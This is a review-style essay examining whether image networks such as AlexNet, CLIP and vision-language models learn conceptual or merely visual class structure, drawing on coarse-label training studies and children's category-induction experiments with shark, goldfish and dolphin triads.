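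Renaming the first pair of labels from "animal" and "vehicle" to "furry" and "metallic" would not change any training target, so it would not change the network. A network trained on broad categories may therefore seem to have learned kinds when the labels have only trained it to use a particular visible feature. One useful control is to train on random groups of classes, equal in number and size to the semantic ones, which shows the effect of merely having fewer labels. Another is to group the classes by appearance, which shows how much of the effect appearance alone can produce.

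Real networks keep more of the photographs' own structure than the linear model does. Yang and colleagues merged CIFAR-10 classes in effectively random pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, yet the last layer kept a trace of the original classes. That trace was small compared with the distances between the merged labels, so it is weak evidence of how arbitrary labels affect the main arrangement.

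### AlexNet with two labels and with nineteen

Huang and colleagues varied the labels on a much larger scale. They took 866 ImageNet classes and retrained AlexNet to sort the pictures into either two groups, living things and artefacts, or 19 narrower ones such as bird, canine, conveyance and device. The networks reached accuracies of 94.7% and 68.7%, respectively. They then measured the similarity between the individual classes to see whether a network that had learned to label cranes and flamingos only as "bird" still kept the two close together.

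Each retrained network had an extra output layer on top of AlexNet's original last layer. To check that it was harmless, the researchers also trained a version with the extra layer and all 1,000 labels. Its class structure correlated with the original AlexNet's at more than 0.90 in every layer, and they used it as the reference for the other two networks.

In the first four layers, the 19-label and two-label networks both correlated with the reference at more than 0.89. They diverged from it in later layers, and in the original last layer the 19-label network correlated with it at 0.89 and the two-label network at 0.65. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of the early layers to the physical properties of the images and the later divergence to the requirements of the task.

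The correlation of 0.89 is high, close to the minimum agreement between two networks that both had 1,000 labels. Most of AlexNet's class structure apparently doesn't depend on having a separate label for every species and object. However, training with 19 labels directly taught the network to separate the broad groups, and that separation could produce much of the correlation. Huang and colleagues report that the nested structure was less prominent with 19 labels and almost absent with two. Computing the correlation separately within each group would show how much of the finer structure remained.

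The figure of 0.65 leaves about 58% of the variation unexplained, so the labels clearly matter in the last layer. The figure also can't show that images alone produce the division between living things and artefacts, because that was the one division the two labels supplied.

The networks also trained on different numbers of photographs, about 1.2 million for the 1,000-label network and 1.1 million for the others, which lacked 134 classes. This difference is probably minor. A larger limitation is that both sets of broad labels came from WordNet, with no random or appearance-based groups for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that labels change the later layers, but not whether the change came from the semantic relatedness of the grouped classes or their visual similarity.

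### Training on the names people use

ImageNet's labels are often narrower than the names people normally use, such as "Dalmatian" instead of "dog". In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) trained the image classifier Inception-v3 on 308 labels at Rosch's basic level, which cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared it with a pretrained version that had learned the original labels.

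The network with basic-level labels gathered the dog breeds into one tight cluster, while the network with narrow labels left them in several. This is unsurprising, because the basic-level labels put all the breeds together. When Peterson and colleagues arranged the representations in a tree, the basic-level network's tree had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things, although no label marked things as natural or artificial. The narrow-label network's tree had no clear structure.

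One explanation is that the basic-level labels removed the need for fine distinctions. With 120 separate dog breeds, the network relies heavily on details of coat and muzzle to keep classes apart. Merging the breeds makes those details unnecessary, so broad visible contrasts account for more of the remaining differences between classes. On this view, the labels revealed structure already present in the photographs, and the network did not have to learn anything from them about natural and artificial kinds.

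Peterson and colleagues also compared the networks with human similarity ratings for 7,140 pairs of images. The basic-level network explained 57% of the variation in the ratings, and the narrow-label network explained 38%. Because one network was ready-made and the other retrained, differences in training other than the labels could have contributed. But when they trained the ready-made network further with basic-level labels, changing only its last block of layers, it also reached 57%, which makes this less likely. A network trained first on basic-level labels and then on narrow ones reached 41%.

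Broad labels don't seem necessary for a good match with people, though. Peterson and colleagues note that earlier work got a very similar result from a different network trained only on narrow labels.

Peterson and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which people learn a new word, such as "dax", from a single picture of a Dalmatian and tend to extend it to other dogs. When they predicted this tendency from distances in the networks, it was extremely weak with narrow labels and stronger in every network that had learned basic-level labels. The labels can therefore change how a network would generalise, as well as how its classes look on a map.

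Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan reported in 2021 that still broader labels have a similar benefit. Training on superordinate labels, alone or with basic-level ones, makes visual representations more robust and more human-like, according to *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*. People judge similarity by both how things look and what kind of thing they are, so a closer match with human judgements doesn't show which of the two the labels strengthened.

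### Labels made from features, WordNet or pixels

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment on broad labels, which includes a control based on appearance. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with between 2 and 64 labels. They compared these with networks trained on the usual 1,000 labels, keeping the photographs, architecture and training settings the same within each comparison.

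The researchers made most of their labels automatically. They passed every training image through a pretrained network, such as AlexNet or CLIP, and found the direction along which the representations varied most. They split the images at the median along this direction to get two groups. Splitting again along the directions with the second and third most variation gave four groups, then eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict each image's group. With eight groups, a label carries at most 3 bits of information about an image, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common labels.

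Mehta and Bonner compared AlexNet with a similar network trained on four groups derived from AlexNet's representations, to see how such labels change the class structure. On a two-dimensional map, the groups overlapped in AlexNet but occupied separate regions in the new network. The new arrangement was more than a simplified copy of the old one. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-label representations to their main directions, the result did not match brain responses the way the coarsely trained networks did.

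Networks trained with as few as eight labels matched recordings from higher visual cortex in people and macaques at least as well as the 1,000-label network did. They also agreed with human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-label network and every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The judgements came from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The general trends were similar when the labels came from superordinate categories in WordNet or from distinctions the researchers chose by hand.

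For the appearance-based control, Mehta and Bonner grouped the images by their raw pixels, so the groups differed in properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these labels matched higher visual cortex less well than an untrained network. The photographs and architecture were unchanged, so the poor match must come from the labels. Using fewer labels therefore doesn't automatically produce the benefit of broad ones.

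The control rules out only the simplest kind of visual similarity as an explanation. Outline shape, parts and complex features remain possible explanations, because the successful groups came from trained networks that respond to all of these. WordNet's categories also differ in their visible parts. Groups based on measured outlines or on listed features such as eyes and wheels would be a much stronger control.

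Mehta and Bonner also found that the untrained network was the best match for macaque primary visual cortex, and that training made little difference to the match with early visual areas in people. They attribute this to the way convolutional networks process small neighbouring regions of an image. The stability of the early layers in Huang and colleagues' experiment may therefore be due to AlexNet's architecture as well as to the photographs.

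A decisive version of the experiment would train one network on Huang and colleagues' 19 semantic groups, another on 19 random groups of the same sizes, and a third on 19 groups matched for outline and parts. If the third network agreed with WordNet as closely as the first did, semantic labels would have no effect beyond the visible features they emphasise. If the first agreed more closely, within groups as well as between them, similarity in outline and parts would not fully explain the difference. It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison on ImageNet's classes.

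### Networks trained without labels

Removing the labels shows what a network can learn from images and a training task that never names a category. In a small simulation in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, a model without labels put cats, dogs, cows, elephants, horses and rabbits in one cluster and tables, desks, chairs and chests of drawers in another, as a taxonomy would. But it also put a plane, a bicycle and an eagle together, because each had two long, thin protrusions, either wings or handlebars.

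The eagle and the bicycle show that the model grouped by shape throughout. Grouping by shape often gave the same result as grouping by kind, so the mammals and the furniture alone would have suggested that the model grouped by kind.

Larger label-free networks learn from tasks such as recognising that two altered versions of a photograph come from the same original. Their classes also follow WordNet to some extent, as the trees for DINOv2 showed. But such a task leads a network to treat two different huskies as alike only if it can use features they share, and labels seem to help it find those features.

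Adding broad labels to label-free training can help a network distinguish narrower classes. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) tested this on ImageNet by measuring how often an image's nearest neighbour in the network's representation belonged to the same class, out of 1,000. Training without labels gave 42.8%. Adding 11 broad labels to the same task raised the figure to 51.4%, although no label separated one breed or tool from another. Training on the 11 labels alone did worse than training without labels. The paper's explanation is that broad labels help a network discard irrelevant patterns in the images, while the label-free task preserves the detail needed for narrow classes.

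### What 162 networks have in common

If photographs determine most of the class structure, networks with different designs and training tasks should learn similar structures. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for shared structure in 162 networks, including supervised classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks trained with captions. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 everyday object categories.

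For each network, they calculated the similarity between every pair of images in the second-to-last layer and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each image has a weight of zero or more on each dimension. Multiplying two images' weights on each dimension and adding the products gives approximately their similarity. For example, if two images have weights of 0.8 and 0.7 on one dimension and at least one of them has a weight of zero on every other dimension, their predicted similarity is 0.56. A dimension with high weights for dogs, horses and cows would raise the predicted similarity between images of these animals.

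Mahner and colleagues then paired each network's dimensions with those of every other network and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared. The highest score was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Repeated analyses of the same network typically reached only 0.84, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic standard.

To find out what the dimensions represented, they asked online participants to judge 1,059 of the 8,100. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 images with the highest weights and chose one of four descriptions:

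| Description | What the images have in common |
|---|---|
| Semantic | An object or concept |
| Visual | A similar appearance, without a shared object or concept |
| Both | An object or concept and a similar appearance |
| Neither | Nothing that the participant could identify |

Participants described 78% of the dimensions that were least consistent across networks as "neither", compared with 4% of the most consistent ones. They described 80% of the most consistent dimensions as either "semantic" or "both". Comparisons with WordNet and with representations of words supported these descriptions. Mahner and colleagues conclude that the networks converge on conceptual properties of objects.

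These descriptions identify what the images have in common, which may differ from what the network used to group them. Sixty-four pictures of mammals share a concept, but they also share eyes, legs and fur. If a network responded only to those parts, participants would still describe the resulting dimension as "semantic" or "both". They could call a dimension purely "visual" only when its images had no object or concept in common, so that description could never apply to a visual feature that coincides with a category.

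The same problem affects another of their measures. For the most consistent dimensions, about 78% of the variation in image weights was between object categories rather than within them. But pictures of one kind of object usually look alike, so visual features would also vary mostly between categories. The results are good evidence that networks share dimensions related to categories, but they don't separate semantic from visual similarity at the level of parts.

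The shared dimensions also make up only part of each network's similarity structure. Removing a dimension found in many networks reduced the accuracy of the reconstructed similarities by about as much as removing one specific to a single network. Two networks can therefore share many recognisable dimensions and still arrange objects quite differently.

The most useful comparison for the question of supervision is among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most consistent dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional structure, geometry and two-dimensional properties, in that order. Removing noise from images gave the lowest consistency score of any task. The task therefore affects which dimensions a network learns, although Mahner and colleagues found no single factor that explained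 consistency across the whole collection.

Changing the training images can also matter. In a separate group of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. But among ten networks trained on ImageNet without labels, the training task made no statistically significant difference.

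### Why most tests of language are not clean

CLIP learns from captions, which can mention anything from an object's kind to its use or setting, and researchers often compare it with an ImageNet classifier to find out what language adds. But the original CLIP also trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million images, and the two networks often have different architectures. A difference between them could come from the language, the amount of data or the architecture.

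Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, found that models differ greatly in how well they match human judgments, even of visual similarity alone. They compared human ratings of 360 pictures of rocks with three kinds of model. Vision-language models, which accept images and answer in text, agreed with people best, followed by CLIP's image networks and then ordinary image classifiers. On the dimension from red to green, the rocks' positions correlated with human positions at 0.009 in the classifier ResNet-50, 0.09 in a CLIP network and 0.75 in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

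If captions caused these differences, language can change which visual features a network uses, as well as adding information about kinds. A change in class structure after training with language would then be ambiguous in the same way as a change after training with broad labels. But Sanders and colleagues' models also differed in their training images. The researchers asked the vision-language models to rate visual similarity, but inferred it from distances for the others. That instruction alone could have led the vision-language models to give colour more weight.

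Nine vision transformers come closer to a fair test because they all learned from the same 15 million images, known as YFCC15M. Some used SimCLR, which learns from images without captions, some used CLIP's method, and some used SLIP, which combines the two. When Mahner and colleagues compared how consistently these networks' dimensions appeared in other models, the networks trained only by CLIP's method scored somewhat lower than the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

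This result doesn't support the idea that captions lead a network towards a more widely shared set of concepts. But it isn't strong evidence of no effect, because there were only nine networks and the estimated effect was fairly large. Before correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value would have been about 0.09. Consistency across networks is also a different measure from agreement with WordNet. Running the crossed shape-and-category images, or the four-way comparison of ImageNet classes, on these nine networks would test the effect of captions on class structure much more directly.

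### Images and captions order the world differently

Captions could bring a network's class structure closer to meaning only to the extent that similarities in language differ from similarities in photographs. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, using photographs with several captions each. They measured similarity between images with DINOv3 and similarity between captions with a language model. A similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

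Image similarity and caption similarity differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs. Two city scenes had an image similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night, had a similarity of 0.44. Two photographs of a small bird on a branch had an image similarity of −0.06, although their captions had a similarity of 0.97.

Averaged over the dataset, the typical difference between DINOv3's similarities and the language model's was 3.3 times the difference between two language models. It was still 2.9 times for CLIP's image and text networks, which are trained together. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the data, because a photograph and its caption contain different information, and that larger models won't remove it.

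Their measure compares the similarity values themselves, so it also counts differences that don't affect the arrangement. If one network's similarities were all 0.5 higher than another's, the two would appear very different even though they ranked every pair identically. This may be why CLIP's image network differed from DINOv3 by 10.9 times the reference value, far more than DINOv3 differed from a language model. The small improvement for CLIP is therefore a poor estimate of how much captions changed its class structure.

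Another of their tests, which depends less on the overall level of similarity, checked whether relations such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" hold between average representations of photographs. Language models had the right answer among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time, and image networks less than 45%. CLIP's image networks did best among the image networks, and its text networks did worst among the language models. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that training on both images and text makes each kind of network more like the other. The image networks again differed in their training photographs, but we would expect this pattern if captions introduced relations that are hard to see.

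Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether a system can name a visual class that it was never trained to connect to language. They connected an ImageNet classifier to a language model and left certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, out of the images and texts used to train the connection. Although the classifier already recognised these objects and the language model could already use the words, the combined system named the missing concept only 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the training included it. If the class structures of the two models had matched closely, the connection should have carried over to the missing concepts more often.

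### Adding vision to a language model

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, adding vision to language models. It compares seven language models with versions of the same models trained to use images. Both versions answered questions about written descriptions of photographs. The questions required knowledge of "is a" links, such as whether a scene with a dog contained a mammal. In six of the seven pairs, the version with vision training did better, even though the test used only text.

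But the arrangement of concepts had hardly changed. Similarities between words before vision training correlated with those after it at 0.95 or higher, and both versions agreed with WordNet about equally well (0.38 to 0.43). In most pairs, the two models also performed similarly when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training mainly made the models better at using taxonomic knowledge they already had.

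They suspected that visual similarity explained part of the improvement, since horses look more like other equines than fish look like other vertebrates. Using separate photographs, they measured how closely each object resembled other members of its broader category. Among questions on which the vision-trained version of Qwen2.5 beat the original, this resemblance predicted the vision-trained version's accuracy (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). For the text-only version, the slope was 0.23 (standard error 0.17) and was not statistically significant.

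The contrast is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The slopes differ by 0.29, and if the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.25. One slope can be significant and the other nonsignificant even when there isn't good evidence that they differ. Qin and colleagues also took visual similarity from the model's own image network, which may already contain category information. They describe the analysis as preliminary, and their experiment doesn't test the reverse case, in which language changes the class structure of a network that has learned from images alone.

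## When would class structure count as conceptual rather than visual?

Whether a class structure is conceptual depends on what concepts are, and psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about that. Some think concepts develop from regularities that people perceive. Others think concepts require knowledge that appearance doesn't supply. Still others think the brain can represent a category through its characteristic visual features.

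Their experiments suggest three tests of whether a network's class structure is conceptual: whether it keeps its groupings when objects change in appearance, whether its representations help infer hidden properties, and whether it revises how it represents an object when told what the object is. A trained image classifier could pass the first, and could pass the second if another program made the inferences, but it can't pass the third because it has no way to receive that information.

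### Three accounts of concepts

The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky is a leading defender of the perceptual view, on which concepts develop from what people perceive. Huang and colleagues describe how this could work in a network. The network breaks objects down into features, so objects that share features activate many of the same units. On this account, the shared units are what relate the objects, and a taxonomy recovered from images is already semantic structure. Huang and colleagues compare AlexNet's progress from broad to narrow groups with that of infants, who can tell animals from vehicles at 7 months but dogs from cats only at 11 months. They concede that AlexNet's moderate correlation with WordNet leaves room for conceptual guidance.

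On the perceptual view, it makes little sense to ask whether a class structure is visual or semantic. The neuropsychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza disagree. *The evaluation of sources of knowledge underlying different conceptual categories* describes a theory that Caramazza helped develop, in which the senses produce a description of an object's structure. This description gives access to a separate, abstract store of knowledge that contains no sensory information. On this theory, a classifier trained on photographs could at best learn the descriptions.

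Mahon and Caramazza also argue that some broad categories are innate. Brain damage can separately impair knowledge of animals, plants or artefacts. They attribute this to brain networks that natural selection shaped to quickly identify things that matter for survival, such as predators and food. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes their theory alongside its rivals.

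The psychologist Susan Gelman also thinks that concepts go beyond appearance, but her argument concerns what people expect of a category. Whales look like fish, fool's gold looks like gold, and glass-snakes look like snakes but are lizards. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) argue that people expect members of a natural kind, such as fish or gold, to share important hidden properties, such as internal organs or chemical structure. They leave open whether children learn this expectation from experience or start out with it, so their position is compatible with a perceptual origin for concepts.

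People who have been blind since birth provide some of the best evidence against a purely visual account. *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features* (Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2017) describes an experiment in which blind participants heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and other objects. Decoders could identify the category from activity in ventral temporal cortex, part of the visual system, and those trained on the blind participants also worked on sighted people looking at pictures. Image statistics can't have shaped the cortex of people who have never seen. However, touch and hearing also reveal regularities, so concepts could still come from perception.

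Evidence from infants is similarly ambiguous. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that the ventrotemporal cortex already represents high-level visual features at two months, with no sign that simple features have to develop first. The division between animate and inanimate becomes more distinct with age. The early appearance of these features suggests innate preparation, but two-month-olds have already had a good deal of visual experience.

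### Category represented through features

Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck think the choice between categories and visual features is too coarse. They distinguish four hypotheses about what a brain region represents, each predicting different responses.

| Hypothesis | What the region represents | Separates categories? | Depends on visual features? | Any separation left after controlling for features? |
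|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | Edge direction, fineness of detail, simple shape | No | – | – |
| Abstract category | Category, independently of appearance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diagnostic features | Combinations of features typical of a category | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature-based category | Category, by means of visual features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For higher visual cortex, they favour the feature-based hypothesis, which Zeman and colleagues call a "feature-dependent categorical code". Under this hypothesis, a region that responds to eyes, fur and tails simply represents those features, whereas under the diagnostic-feature hypothesis it represents animals and uses the features to do so.

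For example, a brain region that responds strongly to faces also prefers curved shapes, coarse detail and things at the centre of gaze. Early visual cortex pairs coarse detail with the edge of the visual field, so the face region can't simply have inherited this combination of preferences from it. Bracci and colleagues argue that the combination makes sense if the region represents faces, because people look directly at faces and rely on coarse detail to tell them apart.

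The hypothesis that a brain region represents animals through their visible features is hard to test by controlling for appearance. If it is true, removing every such feature should also remove the category effect, but an effect that survives may be due to a feature that wasn't measured. Bracci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can control for all visual features in this case. They also warn that finding category information in a region doesn't show that the brain uses it.

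The feature-based description easily fits an image classifier for the classes it was trained on. Training makes the output unit for "toy poodle" respond to toy poodles by combining visual features. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output unit for "animal" or "vehicle", but its representations may separate these superordinate categories merely because their members differ in diagnostic features.

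### Broad categories in unrecognisable images

Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) used unrecognisable pictures called "texforms", which evoked the same broad layout of animals and objects in visual cortex as the originals. A texture-synthesis program makes texforms by removing clear contours and three-dimensional shape, leaving local texture and coarse form. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* explains that the texforms also reproduced the layout of things that are large or small in real life.

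The same paper repeats the comparison on AlexNet with 120 original pictures and 120 texforms, divided equally among big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects. It arranges 400 artificial units in a grid, so that neighbouring units respond to similar patterns in AlexNet's second-to-last layer. It then measures how strongly each unit prefers animals to objects, and big things to small ones. The preferences for the originals and the texforms correlated at 0.93 for animals versus objects and 0.85 for big versus small things.

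AlexNet's broadest division therefore needs little more than texture and coarse form. But the correlation shows only that the pattern of preferences was the same. It would still have been high if every unit's preference for animals had been half as strong for texforms, so recognisable details could strengthen the division without changing its layout.

The brain's response to texforms also doesn't rule out a role for category. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can still sort texforms into animals and objects, or big and small things, so a texform may suggest "animal" without suggesting any particular animal. Bracci and colleagues raise a related objection to an experiment with scrambled pictures. They argue that the pictures kept visual properties that go with the categories,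 so a region that represents category through features should respond to the scrambled pictures too.

*Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* also finds that intermediate features account for most of the broad grouping. It uses the layers of a ResNet, one at a time, to simulate responses in human visual cortex. Features from the first layer produced no clear broad groups. Features from layer 4 separated non-biological objects from everything else. Features from layers 10 to 19, well before the classification layer, produced separate clusters for non-biological objects, living things and background scenes.

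### A shark, a goldfish and a dolphin

Developmental psychologists faced the same confound when they asked whether young children reason from a thing's kind or its appearance. Gelman and Markman showed 4-year-olds sets of three pictures. In one set, the experimenter called a tropical fish and a shark "fish" and a dolphin "dolphin". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water, then asked how the shark breathes. The shark looked more like the dolphin but shared its name with the tropical fish.

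Adults confirmed that the look-alike pairs looked more similar than the same-kind pairs, rating them 5.49 and 2.46 respectively for visual similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. Another group of adults answered harder questions about the triads, such as which side of a blackbird's heart has an aortic arch, and gave the answer that matched kind rather than appearance 86% of the time.

The table shows the children's results. Guessing would give 50%.

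| Condition | Answers that followed kind |
|---|---|
| Name and looks conflict | 68% |
| Same test, with clearer instructions | 73% |
| Name and looks agree | 88% |
| No information about the other two pictures | 53% |
| Same kind, but different words, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" | 63% |
| Choosing a coloured dot for the third picture | 57% |
| Properties that depend on appearance, such as weight | 49% |

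In the first two conditions, no child consistently based their answers on appearance. The children couldn't have known the answers already, because they did no better than guessing when they saw only the third picture. Gelman and Markman conclude that by age 4, children use categories to infer hidden properties even when appearances suggest a different answer.

The children were somewhat selective about when they followed kind. They did so only 49% of the time when the experimenter asked about weight, for which looks are a better guide. The coloured dots are less convincing evidence of selectivity because the 57% result, though not significantly above chance, was close to the 63% for different words, and each condition had only 16 children.

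### Could the name be just another feature?

Sloutsky and Fisher replied in 2004 that the children might have been judging by overall similarity, with a shared name counting as one similar feature. They calculated similarity from both names and appearances and found that it accurately predicted children's answers in the triad task.

A simple calculation, which is not Sloutsky and Fisher's own model, shows why this is plausible. Suppose children choose each answer in proportion to its similarity, as rated by adults. If they used looks alone, they would choose the answer of the same kind 2.46/(2.46 + 5.49), or 31%, of the time. To produce the observed 68%, a shared name would have to multiply similarity by about 4.7. With the same multiplier, children should be right 91% of the time when name and looks agree, close to the observed 88%. Children with no idea of hidden properties could therefore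 have produced both results.

The other conditions are harder for this simple version to explain. "Rabbit" and "bunny" are different words, so the prediction falls back to roughly 31%, but the children followed kind 63% of the time. The calculation also predicts 68% for questions about weight, since the names and pictures are unchanged, but the actual figure was 49%. A more flexible similarity account could explain both results. Children often hear "rabbit" and "bunny" used for the same animals, so they may associate the words, and a question about weight may draw their attention to size. But with these additions, the account is hard to distinguish from one in which children have some knowledge of kinds.

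*When Looks Are Everything* (2007) used invented, animal-like creatures, rather than familiar kinds, whose appearance conflicted with their category. Children aged 4 and 5 learned the categories easily and used them to classify the creatures, but ignored them when inferring properties. Children who can sort things into a category evidently don't always reason from it. But an invented category may give children little reason to expect hidden similarities, and Gelman's claim is about natural kinds.

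Early word learning also seems to depend heavily on appearance. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) used new words and a matching task to separate taxonomic from perceptual similarity. Younger children relied on how objects looked rather than on their taxonomic category.

This is compatible with the triad results because the tasks differ. Imai and colleagues' participants had to work out which things a new word covers, while Gelman and Markman told children the category and asked what followed from it. Gelman and Markman expect children to rely much more on appearance when they form categories on their own. Forming categories is the closer parallel to a classifier's class structure, so children's success with the triads is weak evidence about what such a structure contains.

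### Keeping a grouping when appearance changes

A network could pass the first test by keeping its groupings when objects lose the appearance typical of their kind. AlexNet still separates animals from objects in texforms, which lack clear contours. Kubilius and colleagues found that networks also kept their category structure for silhouettes, which lack texture. Neither result is enough, because the remaining cues still correlate with category.

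A stricter test would use objects with visual cues that suggest the wrong category. The cow-shaped mug was meant to be such an object, but it also looks like a mug. Researchers could train a network on ordinary pictures of several kinds of animal and object, then test it on new pictures in which first the texture, then the outline, then the parts suggest the wrong category. A grouping that persists across more of these changes is harder to explain by any one visual feature.

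A fixed classifier could pass such a test in principle. Its representation depends only on the pixels, but training can make very different pictures produce similar representations. For example, fine-tuning AlexNet on look-alikes labelled as animals moved its representations of new look-alikes towards those of animals. However, identical pictures always produce identical representations, so a classifier can't separate gold from fool's gold if their photographs show no difference. A person who saw only the photographs couldn't either.

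A network that passed this test would meet the perceptual view's criterion for conceptual structure, and the result would be at least consistent with the feature-based view. Mahon and Caramazza could still object that the network has learned a flexible visual description without any of the knowledge that would make that description a concept.

### Inferring what the picture doesn't show

The second test is whether a network's representation supports inferring hidden properties from an object's kind. An ordinary classifier can't make these inferences itself because it outputs only class names, but researchers could add a small program that learns a property from the network's representations of some classes and predicts it for others. ImageNet contains the classes for a version of the shark triad, with goldfish, great white sharks and killer whales.

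Suppose a network represents each class by two numbers, the first for kind and the second for looks:

- goldfish: (1, −2)
- great white shark: (1, 2)
- killer whale: (−1, 2)

The shark is 4 away from the goldfish but only 2 from the killer whale. A program that copies the property of the nearest class would therefore predict that sharks surface to breathe. The first number separates fish from mammals, but with only one example of each, the program has no basis for weighting it above the second. If the program learned from many fish and mammals of varied shapes, it could learn to ignore the second number and correctly predict that sharks don't surface to breathe.

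A fixed classifier could therefore help pass this test but couldn't pass it alone. If the program needed only one fish and one mammal as examples across many such triads, kind would already dominate the distances between classes. If it needed hundreds of examples, the network would contain information about kind, but its class structure would mostly follow something else.

The test should also include properties that depend on looks, as Gelman and Markman's did. If a network's distances always reflected kind rather than looks, it would wrongly predict that a shark weighs about as much as a goldfish. Ideally, the same representation could be used to predict how an animal breathes from its kind and how much it weighs from its size.

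Success would still not rule out visual features. Sharks have gill slits and an upright tail fin, while a killer whale's tail is horizontal, so a program could predict how an animal breathes from these details. On the feature-based view, these details may be how the network represents fish, whereas on the diagnostic-feature hypothesis they are all that it represents.

Failure to infer properties from categories also may not show that a network lacks concepts. The children in *When Looks Are Everything* learned new categories but didn't use them to infer properties. If they had still acquired concepts, then a network doesn't have to make this kind of inference to have concepts either.

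### Revising when someone says what a thing is

The triads contain an example of the third test. In the condition where name and looks agreed, the experimenter showed the same shark but called it a "dolphin". Averaged over the triads, children gave the answer that went with the look-alike 88% of the time in this condition, and 32% of the time when the name went with the other picture. The pictures were the same, so the name must have caused the change, whether it worked as a sign of kind or as another feature.

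A fixed image classifier can't pass this test because its only input is the image, and it represents the same picture the same way whatever anyone says about it. Researchers can retrain it with new labels, but that produces a different network and usually takes many examples, whereas the child needed only one word.

However, young children don't revise their groupings in response to every kind of information. Gelman and Markman describe a study by Frank Keil, who told children that an animal that looked exactly like a skunk had a raccoon's heart and gave birth to raccoon babies. The youngest children still called it a skunk, and children accepted that its insides mattered only from about second grade. Preschool children would therefore fail a test that required a network to revise its groupings in response to biological facts. The 4-year-olds did meet the weaker requirement of accepting a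 name.

CLIP's image network can't pass either version alone, because CLIP processes images and text separately and a caption doesn't change how it represents the picture. A vision-language model that feeds both into a shared language model could pass. Researchers could show it the shark, call it a "fish" in one trial and a "dolphin" in another, and ask how the animal breathes. They would need to include synonyms and questions about weight, because the model might otherwise succeed by matching words. They would also need to check whether the name changes how the model represents the pictured animal or only its answer, since a language model can use taxonomic knowledge without using the picture. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment on a current model.
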